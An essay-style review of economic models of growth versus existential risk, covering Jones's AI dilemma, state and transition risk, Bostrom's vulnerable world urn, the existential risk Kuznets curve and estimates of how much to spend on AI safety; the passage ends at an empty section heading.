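*The A.I. Dilemma* begins with a technology that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a hazard δ for as long as people use it. After T years of use, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level and the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Using the technology for one more year risks losing u(c) with probability δ, and raises consumption by gc, which is worth gcu′(c). People should stop when the two are equal:

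$$\delta\,u(c) = g\,c\,u'(c), \qquad\text{or}\qquad v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

They should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they multiply both sides.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a hazard of 1 percent. People should then continue until the multiple rises from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, this happens when log c reaches 4, after a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it happens when 7c − 1 reaches 10, after consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

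| γ | Consumption when people stop | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. The multiple is already above that, so people should stop at once whatever γ is. Jones admits he made up both hazard rates, and the results are very sensitive to differences smaller than anyone can estimate for AI. With a γ of 1, raising the hazard from 1 percent to 1.5 cuts the period of use from 40 years to less than seven, and above 1.67 percent the period is zero.

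The rule also applies to ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk for the century works out to about 0.18 percent a year, so g/δ is about 11. If growth caused all of that risk and halting growth would remove it, people with a γ of 2 should halt growth after 27 years, when they are 71 percent richer. People with a γ of 1 should continue for about 250 years and accept a 36 percent chance of extinction over that time.

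Poor people should accept more risk in such gambles than rich people. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and should accept less than 0.8 percent for the same growth. A global decision about a risky technology would therefore depend heavily on whose consumption sets the standard.

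### A single gamble, and infinite wealth

Jones also considers a technology that carries all of its risk at the moment of launch. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year in addition to the death rate. If U₀ is the value of the future without the technology and U_AI its value after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk is

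$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}$$

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2, because it raises the utility of a year from 6 to the ceiling of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, people should accept up to a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. But ordinary growth will raise utility toward the same ceiling anyway, which halves the gain, so they should accept at most a one-in-fourteen chance, or 7.1 percent.

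*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result for an AI that might take control from humans. A planner with realistic risk aversion who could not eliminate the risk of extinction would often prefer not to build it. This preference reverses only if utility can rise without limit.

The ceiling is the most questionable part of the argument. A γ of 2 implies that infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than the average American's life today. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden (2024) reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling. A thousand years ago, even the richest person couldn't buy modern medicine. If AI made life twice as good as it is now (Cowen's guess about technology in general), and nothing else could, the acceptable risk would be 46 percent instead of 7.1 percent.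 Advocates of speed should therefore argue that AI will bring new kinds of goods, since more of the existing kinds can justify very little risk.

### Longer lives and a longer view

Halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. With Jones's discounting, a life at today's death rate is worth 50 years, because the 1 percent death rate and the 1 percent discount rate add up to 2 percent. Halving the death rate makes it worth 67 years. That gain alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction, whatever γ is. In his 2025 talk, Jones says that each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. He assumes that, apart from discounting, people value their second century as much as their first. Risk-averse people of the sort Bostrom described would accept less risk.

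In Jones's model, people who care more about the future accept less extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but more if it also reduces mortality. When γ is 2, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent.

This happens because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean the population grows faster forever. In his example, each future year counts for 0.55 percent less than the one before at today's death rate, but only 0.05 percent less once the death rate has halved. The future is then worth about eleven times as much with AI as without it, so a one in eleven chance of getting it is enough to justify the risk. Jones shows that a large risk can be acceptable even without endless population growth. If a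 fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian should accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it.

Both results depend on the assumption that people could never get the longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate fifty years later than AI, the 91 percent falls to about 22 percent, leaving consumption aside. In the example with a fixed number of births, the acceptable risk falls almost to zero, because AI would bring the gain forward by only fifty years, while extinction would eliminate the whole future. Longtermists who think medicine will keep advancing can therefore reject the 91 percent without rejecting Jones's mathematics.

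### Extinction and separate deaths

In these calculations, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones (2010), an early draft of *Life and Growth*, says that the death rate in the model can represent either. For a selfish person the two are equally bad, since both mean a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones concedes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that treating it as worse could lower the acceptable risks.

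*The A.I. Dilemma* assumes that birth rates never adjust, so a plague that killed a tenth of humanity would leave the population a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been, forever. The loss therefore equals that from a 10 percent chance of extinction, even when Jones counts future generations. But real populations often recover from plagues and wars. If humanity made up its numbers within a century or two, the plague would do little harm after that, while a 10 percent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of a tenth of the entire future.

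Jones also adds up people's wellbeing without giving extra weight to at least some of them surviving. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried several ways of valuing population size, assuming AI brings infinite consumption. If AI doubles population growth from 1 percent a year to 2, and twice as many people count as twice as good, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. It falls to 36 percent if each additional person adds less value than the last, and to 8 percent if that value declines faster. The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on how much better than extinction we judge the present population to be. The 36 percent comes from setting today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people already alive add nothing to the total.

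### Waiting for a safer technology

Jones mentions only in closing that safety work might lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until such work can lower it no further. His figures, like the limits in Bostrom's now-or-never choice, therefore don't settle whether to launch now or later. With a γ of 2, growth of 10 percent, a halved death rate and a 20 percent risk from launching today, waiting a year is worthwhile on Jones's assumptions if it lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. People go on living fairly well during that year, so they lose little by waiting.

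Houlden made two changes to the model of a technology that people can switch on and off. One is that ordinary growth of 2 percent a year continues whenever the AI is off, so switching it off now means slower growth rather than no growth. This change alone cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15 when γ is just above 1, growth under AI is 10 percent and the hazard is 1 percent. With a γ of 2, the best period falls from 4.5 years to zero.

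The other change is a pause for safety research before anyone switches the AI on. Growth under AI is now 30 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 1 percent. In the most favorable case Houlden tried, a six-month pause raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent. Houlden then let the pause be any length, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of the pause. At first the best pauses ranged from zero to about thirteen years, and a pause seemed worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and people either had a fairly low γ or discounted the future very little.

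In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. The original code had settled on answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so its results are not reliable evidence against a long pause. New code found that pausing was worthwhile in cases where the old results showed no pause. This makes sense because people with a high γ gain little from rapid growth, so they lose little by waiting for it. For example, with a γ of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause in this model is about 15 years, by which time the hazard has fallen to roughly 0.2 percent.

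Houlden assumes that waiting itself makes AI safer, and warns that a pause without investment in safety research would not.

### Who decides, and how often

Jones imagines one planner who weighs everyone's interests and decides once. Harsimony asks what would happen if a society applied the resulting risk limits at several turning points. When γ is above 1, gambles for wealth are partly self-limiting because people already near the ceiling have little left to gain. Gambles for longer life lack this limit, since each halving of the death rate justifies a 50 percent extinction risk if nobody discounts the future and the number of births is fixed. A society that accepted five such gambles in a row would have a 3 percent chance of surviving them all. Because each gamble looks reasonable by itself, a planner who expects several dangerous technologies should set a limit on their combined risk.

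In reality, several companies and governments can each launch a risky technology without the others' consent. In his 2025 talk, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. If a founder with a γ of about 1 would accept a 35 percent risk for faster growth, and most other people have a γ of 2 and would accept 4.9 percent, the founder's preference determines the risk everyone faces. A planner can also stop after four and a half years, but a company might not if its competitors carried on.

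Finally, Jones assumes that people who refuse the gamble are safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that much of this research uses "static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe", although dangerous technologies already exist. The society that halted growth after 27 years would still have nuclear weapons and laboratories. If these kept extinction risk at even a tenth of Ord's estimate, the society would still face about a 17 percent chance of extinction over the next thousand years.

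## Risk from having a technology and risk from developing it

Whether faster progress would help a society that already has dangerous technologies depends on how the danger arises. Most writers on this question use a distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

State risk comes from living with a given level of technology, and it grows with the time spent at that level. The usual example is a nuclear arsenal. A crisis or a false alarm might start a war in any year, so keeping the arsenal for fifty years is far more dangerous than keeping it for one.

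Transition risk, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from developing or introducing something new. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15. They had assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, would hardly react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The test didn't threaten humanity, but the danger had the form of a transition risk because it came from the experiment, not from the passage of time. Delaying the test by ten years would have made it safer only if somebody had used the time to study lithium-7.

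Many dangers, such as engineered pathogens, are of both kinds. Slides that Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented in January 2025 classify knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses as a state risk and the work of a frontier virology lab as a transition risk. A new strain may leak when a lab first makes it. Once the recipe is public, somebody could use it in any later year, until vaccines or better detection make it less dangerous. If nobody invented anything for ten years, the danger from new strains would disappear during that time, but the danger from published recipes would continue.

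*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats asteroids and nuclear war as state risks and the first superintelligence as a transition risk. Once a superintelligence arrives, either it has caused a catastrophe or it is friendly and can prevent the other catastrophes.

### Adding up danger by technology level

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone and leave out government policy. They assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and that technology passes through each level once on its way up. To find the cumulative risk H, we could add up the hazard year by year. They add it up level by level. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent there, and the time is shorter when technology moves faster. If Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, then

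$$H = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Doubling the speed halves each level's contribution to the risk. Suppose humanity must pass through three stages of 50 years each and is safe afterwards.

| Stage | Hazard per year | Added to H at normal speed | Added to H at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Second | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Third | 0.05% | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
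| Total | | 0.225 | 0.1125 |
| Chance of survival | | 80% | 89% |

This is the possibility that Ord's arithmetic left open, in which skipping a year also skips its danger.

At double speed, people enter the dangerous second stage after 25 years instead of 50. This lowers their chance of surviving the first 50 years from 95 percent to 90 percent, and the gain from moving faster appears only after year 70. Somebody who cares mainly about the next few decades should therefore want to slow down, while somebody who cares about the distant future should want to speed up. The two camps usually take nearly the opposite positions.

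The example assumes that safety eventually comes. If the hazard never falls far enough, H is infinite and humanity's chance of lasting forever is zero, with or without a temporary acceleration. Acceleration can still shorten the time humanity can expect to survive. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for 50 years and then 0.3 percent a year forever, humanity can expect to last 366 years. If acceleration brings the higher hazard after 25 years instead, humanity can expect to last 350 years.

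A permanent acceleration can do more, because it may make an infinite H finite. In the earlier table of falling hazards, humanity had no chance of lasting forever with a hazard of 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/100), but a 90% chance when the bracket was squared. If the hazard is 0.1% divided by the technology level, humanity gets the first result when technology grows linearly and the second when it grows with the square of time.

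### When the danger comes from development

For transition risk, the hazard depends on how fast people are developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), on the speed. Leaving out policy again, and writing k(A) for how dangerous each level is to develop,

$$\delta = k(A)\,\dot A^{\,\zeta} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad H = \int k(A)\,\dot A^{\,\zeta-1}\,dA$$

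Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so it multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1). Starting from the same 80 percent chance of survival, the results are:

| ζ | Survival at half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 89% | 80% | 64% |

When ζ is 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard, so the risk is state risk. When ζ is 1, the risk from each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are running, as in Jones's roulette model. Ten experiments that each have a one in 10,000 chance of disaster are equally dangerous whether people run them all this year or one a year for a decade.

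ζ is above 1 if experiments are more dangerous together than one at a time. For instance, a health system that could contain one leaked pathogen might not cope with three. Shared precautions work in the opposite direction. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases guards against every biological experiment under way at the time, so it does more good per dollar when there are many of them, whereas each lab has to buy its own safety equipment. If governments choose their precautions well, acceleration can therefore reduce risk even at some values of ζ above 1.

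ζ seems very hard to measure for existential risk, because that would require comparing how often civilizations destroy themselves at different speeds. Laboratory accident records might provide some evidence, but only about small accidents.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the best-known picture of transition risk. It compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many balls, mostly white (beneficial) and some in shades of gray. It has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, and notes that humanity cannot un-invent a technology.

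His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make from common materials. If anyone could destroy a city with some metal, glass and an electric current, a few people would do it. The hypothesis in the title is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, a threshold well short of extinction. He thinks today's governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everybody condemns, or solve global problems together.

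If each ball has the same small chance of being black, humanity's chance of survival depends only on the number of draws. With a 0.2 percent chance per ball, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving a hundred draws, whether they take ten years or a thousand. The urn is then a case where ζ is 1. But drawing faster makes any disaster happen sooner, and humanity loses the years in between.

But easy nuclear weapons would create a very dangerous state that lasted until somebody found a defense or a way to police them, rather than destroy civilization the moment they were invented. Bostrom's example is therefore partly a risk from having a technology, like the risk from the arsenals. If the next invention is the defense, people should develop it quickly. If safety depends on better policing and stronger international government, the remedies Bostrom mostly discusses, faster invention may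 only leave less time to build them.

### Protection that keeps its own pace

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model treats everything that affects the hazard as part of technology, so accelerating technology brings forward vaccines, treaties and good judgment along with weapons. This is the model's weakest assumption. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, but governments didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. Faster progress in physics would probably not have sped up the diplomacy.

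Suppose that doubling the speed in the three-stage example brings the second stage forward to year 25, but the protections that end it still arrive in year 100 and the third stage still lasts 50 years. The second stage then lasts 75 years instead of 50, so H rises from 0.225 to 0.275 and the chance of survival falls from 80 percent to 76 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme counterexample themselves. The hazard is the technology level multiplied by a protective factor that falls with the square of time, whatever happens to technology. To put numbers on it, let the hazard start at 0.1 percent a year and measure t in centuries:

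$$\delta_t = 0.1\% \times (1+t)^k \times (1+t)^{-2}$$

The first bracket represents technology and the second represents protection. Humanity has an 82 percent chance of lasting forever if k is 0.5, but no chance if an acceleration raises k to 1.5. In the second case, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite.

The same thing happens if protection does come from technology but only the dangerous fields speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result covers only balanced acceleration. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace.

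*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (2022) argues that existential risk is already unsustainably high, and that a general boost to technology from quantum computing would therefore raise it. This conclusion follows if governance fails to keep up with technology, which the paper also assumes. The high level of risk isn't enough to support it, since people in a dangerous state may have good reason to hurry through it.

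A participant in a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objected that if today's risk is low, growth means going through a period of higher risk before reaching safety. In the simple model, waiting before that period only adds danger, because people have to go through it anyway. But waiting can reduce total risk if people use the time to make the later stages less dangerous. Ten more years at the end of the first stage would add 0.01 to H, and the second and third stages together contribute 0.175, so the wait is worthwhile if it makes those two stages at least 6 percent less dangerous. That seems a modest goal for ten years' work, provided the work addresses the dangers of those stages.

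McAleese makes a similar comparison for superintelligence, guessing that each year of safety research before it arrives lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for all the other risks add up to about 0.07 percent a year. If both guesses are right, delaying superintelligence reduces total risk, even if superintelligence would have eliminated all the other risks. This would still be true if the one-point estimate were several times too high. But the estimate would be irrelevant if safety research stopped whenever AI development did.

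*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both kinds of risk over an 18-month period of rapid AI development. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Half the hazard comes from running each AI model and half from each step to a stronger one, with the parameter ζ set to 1. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that limit the computing power for capability research stretch the period to 30 months and raise the probability by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model runs for longer. In ten versions where safety research works, rules of this type, which also reserve a quarter of the computing power for safety research, lower the probability by 15 to 71 points. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements, but they show that how the extra time is used matters much more than the delay itself.

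In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers wait at a fairly safe level and then cross the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the AI that exists by then is too dangerous to wait with. The benefit of the early pause depends on ζ being 1. If ζ is higher, the faster progress afterwards could increase the risk.

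The cause of an acceleration can also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing AI companies and finds that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether this raises or lowers the risk when AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above a certain size, beyond which companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A single exponent on speed can't represent this, because two accelerations of the same size may give developers different reasons to be careful.

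### From faster to fast enough

The December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* called the tradeoff between growth and survival "typically illusory" and concluded that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster technological development. It also cautioned that the effect on transition risk was ambiguous and that its results were not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

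Some of its readers left out the warning. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *AI acceleration*, argued that taking the ten steps to safe AI in five years instead of twenty would mean less exposure to danger, and ended by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. This is correct for state risk, but the authors' slides from the same month list building an AI with unknown but immediate impact as an example of transition risk, where the time spent on each step may not matter at all.

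In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. Above it, there is a tradeoff between the two, of the kind Jones studied. This is because, according to a passage reproduced in *Strategy*, a commentary from the business newsletter 2PM, faster growth reduces state risk but increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1). The safest rate is then finite, and it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

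A simple version shows how weak the word "positive" can be. Let s be the speed of progress compared with today's, and let S and T be the cumulative state risk and transition risk at today's speed. Then

$$H(s) = \frac{S}{s} + T\,s^{\,\zeta-1}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad s^* = \left(\frac{S}{(\zeta-1)\,T}\right)^{1/\zeta}$$

for any ζ above 1. If ζ is 2, the best speed depends on how today's risk divides between the two kinds.

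| Share of risk that is state risk | Speed with the lowest risk |
|---|---|
| 80% | twice today's |
| 50% | today's |
| 20% | half of today's |
| 1% | a tenth of today's |

All four speeds are positive, though two would require a drastic slowdown. *Strategy* nevertheless interpreted the paper as showing that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. At least in models of this kind, the new result rules out zero as the safest speed for a world that already has nuclear weapons. That result doesn't require knowing S, T and ζ, but whether the world should now speed up or slow down depends on them.

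## Whether richer societies buy enough safety

The calculations so far treat the danger of each technology as fixed, but people can pay to reduce it, and there is reason to expect them to pay more as they grow richer. A rich society gains little from more consumption and has a lot to lose, which is how Hall and Jones explained the rise in American health spending. If people think about extinction in the same way, the hazard rate may rise while societies acquire dangerous technologies, then fall once they care more about safety than about further consumption. This path is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Later economists applied his idea to pollution. Such a curve would provide an economic reason to believe in a time of perils, which Thorstad complained that nobody had properly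 defended.

### Consumer goods and safety goods

Aschenbrenner first modeled the curve in a 2019 draft, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published a later version in 2020. People in his model produce either consumer goods or safety goods, such as pollution controls, secure laboratories and arms treaties. If C is total consumption, G is the total supply of safety goods and k is a constant, the hazard rate is

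$$\delta = k\,\frac{C^{a}}{G^{b}}$$

He uses totals instead of amounts per person because the danger of nuclear winter, for example, depends on how many weapons exist in the world.

If safety always gets the same share of workers and scientists, consumer goods and safety goods grow together. When both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(a−b). It falls by 29 percent if a is 1 and b is 1.5, but rises by 41 percent if a is 1.5 and b is 1. In the second case, the hazard keeps rising with each doubling until a catastrophe occurs.

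A planner can escape that fate by moving people into safety work as they get richer. If a is only moderately larger than b, the hazard rises and then falls. If a is much larger and new ideas quickly get harder to find, catastrophe is unavoidable. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay in which Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth lowers total risk, because people value life more as they get richer and so move resources into safety sooner.

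Thorstad objected in *High risk, low reward* that technology is a more plausible source of the danger than consumption. Aschenbrenner's later model, written with Philip Trammell, treats technology as the source instead.

### Giving up consumption for safety

In the 2024 version of this later model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology, A, set the most that people could consume. A planner then chooses the share x that they actually consume, so C = Ax. The remainder pays for safety. It includes both money spent on things like detecting pandemics and output that society loses by banning dangerous ways of producing it. The hazard rate is

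$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

where α measures how much danger new technology adds and β how much people can reduce it by consuming less.

Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and people consume everything they can, facing a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If technology doubles and they still consume everything, the hazard doubles to 0.2 percent. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, the hazard falls to 0.05 percent. If they give up 29 percent of what they could consume, the hazard stays at 0.1 percent and they still consume 41 percent more than before.

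This only works if β is greater than α. Otherwise the hazard would not fall even if people spent every gain on safety, and they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink to nothing.

Lasting survival also requires γ, the curvature of utility, to be above 1. The planner should keep cutting consumption until the last 1 percent cut costs as much as it is worth. In terms of utility, that cut costs 1 percent of C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by β percent, which is worth 1 percent of βδv, where v is the value of civilization's future. Setting the two equal gives

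$$\delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta\,v}$$

If γ is above 1, the numerator shrinks toward zero as people get richer, while v levels off. The hazard then falls exponentially, and the cumulative risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for humanity to last forever. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Most estimates of γ are above 1, but some are not.

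While people are poor, even the first small cut is not worth making, so the planner lets the hazard rise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that having no safety effort until the hazard peaks is unappealing, but say that a small change to the hazard equation would fix this without affecting the long run.

The planner in this model can be quite impatient. People who heavily discount the future still don't want to die, and the richer they are, the more they will pay to avoid it.

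### A 65 percent chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that begins in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and γ is 1.5. They chose the other numbers so that the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, the figure from the Stern Review, and starts to fall about 25 years from now. In this simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent.

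The time of perils in this simulation is long. After peaking at about 0.18 percent a year, the hazard takes nearly a century and a half to halve, and about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Two centuries after the peak, people are more than four times as rich as they were at the peak, but they consume only about 8 percent of what they could. A society with very powerful technology might have to forgo most of what that technology makes possible, so this figure may be less extreme than it sounds.

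In this simulation, suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Humanity skips ten years of hazard, which removes about 0.011 from a cumulative risk of 0.43. Lowering every future hazard by 2.6 percent would do as much good. If Ord is right about how much work even a one-year advance would take, a ten-year advance would take a lot of work for a gain of only 0.7 points.

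The leap in technology helps only if it lasts. Before the hazard peaks, a temporary boom that makes technology 10 percent more advanced than usual raises the hazard by 10 percent for as long as the boom continues. After the peak, the planner responds by buying more safety, and the same boom lowers the hazard by about 2 percent.

Greater patience would reduce risk more than greater wealth would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that both make a planner give up more consumption for safety, but better technology also adds danger. With the simulation's numbers, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard by 13 percent once safety efforts are under way, while halving the discount rate lowers it by about 43 percent in the long run.

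### How much to spend on AI safety

The simulation says little about what societies should spend on safety now. Jones tried to answer that question for AI in his 2025 paper. He imagines that AI will either kill everyone or not at the end of a period of about ten years, and that money spent before then lowers the risk. The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

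Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk of extinction over the whole period, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With values he considers cautious (0.01, 1 percent and 180), the answer is about 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

Jones's fuller model assumes a 1 percent risk. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Because all these numbers are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These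 runs give no weight to future generations. With modest concern for them, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile in 84 percent of runs.

However, Jones's results seem too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. Jones values removing the entire 1 percent risk at only $100,000 per person, and the spending would remove only about a third of that risk. He appears to compare the value of a life with one year's consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

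Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. On Jones's main assumptions, it would reduce the risk by 0.033 percentage points, which is worth about $3,300. The spending would be worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.5 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The spending can still be justified if one accepts those estimates, gives substantial weight to future people, or thinks safety work is more effective than Jones assumes.

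Actual spending is far lower. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Ord estimated that the whole world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, such as the cost of regulations and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But even a hundred times as much would be only $10 billion, about 3 percent of Jones's figure. DT Next's *Future-proofing* points out that the world is meanwhile putting trillions of dollars into speeding up AI.

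The first few billion dollars should also do much more good than the last few hundred billion. If Americans spent $10 billion a year for ten years, it would cost them about $300 each in total. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. I have seen no proof that it would, but that is only about one 300th of a 1 percent risk.

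Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case for preventing catastrophes in general. As Jones describes their work, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending even if it gives no weight to future generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley for the view that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal, even at a conventional discount rate. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that current work on AI safety is insufficient. If these writers are right, governments are not acting as the planner in the Kuznets model would.

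### Countries and companies instead of a planner

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that models in which richer societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data. But some of the best-known evidence is the rise in health spending, which mostly shows people buying safety for themselves. A country that secures its laboratories shares the benefit with the whole world, unlike a person who buys a heart operation.

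In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh gives five reasons why societies underinvest in survival. Future people cannot vote or pay for protection. Each country hopes that others will bear the cost. Companies earn more from powerful technologies than from safeguards. Policymakers may underestimate risks that have no track record, and they get little credit for disasters that never happen. More wealth does not remove any of these problems.

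We can get a rough idea of how much the second problem matters by changing Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Suppose the world consists of equally large countries, each of which creates an equal share of the danger and cares only about its own citizens. In a world of twenty such countries, each gets only a twentieth of the benefit of its own caution. With everything else in the simulation unchanged, the approximate results are:

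| Countries deciding separately | Safety efforts begin | Highest hazard per year | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in 25 years | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | in 50 years | 0.28% | 49% |
| 20 | in 130 years | 1.6% | 2% |

Risk in the bottom row still follows a Kuznets curve, but the fall comes too late for almost everyone. A ten-year leap in technology still raises the chance of survival, but only by about 0.02 percentage points. If the twenty countries could form two blocs that each acted as one, the chance of survival would rise by 47 percentage points.

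Rivalry between countries can be more dangerous than neglect of safety. Shulman argued that a planner who weighed consumption against danger for the whole world would build no nuclear weapons. Countries build them because they fear one another, and that fear does not disappear when they get richer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one reader found Shulman's criticisms persuasive and worried that others were treating a simple model as strong evidence.

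AI companies are in a similar position. Jones told Gilson that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each company leave all of them worse off. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would change little, and that it may be more careful than its competitors, so it might as well race. Timothy Currie points out in a thesis on AI races that existing papers have largely studied what a benevolent planner would do.

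The hazard equation is another weak point, even with a perfect planner. Nobody has measured α or β, and they may change as technology does. Safety may be expensive today and cheap once AI can do much of the work, or the opposite may happen. People could also switch to less dangerous goods without consuming less overall. The path of the hazard will depend on which technologies arrive first, how dangerous they are and how well institutions cope, and two constant exponents can't capture this. A more reliable conclusion is that wealth makes people willing to pay more for survival. That is a benefit of growth, but it doesn't ensure that they will pay enough.

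### Why the result depends on regulation

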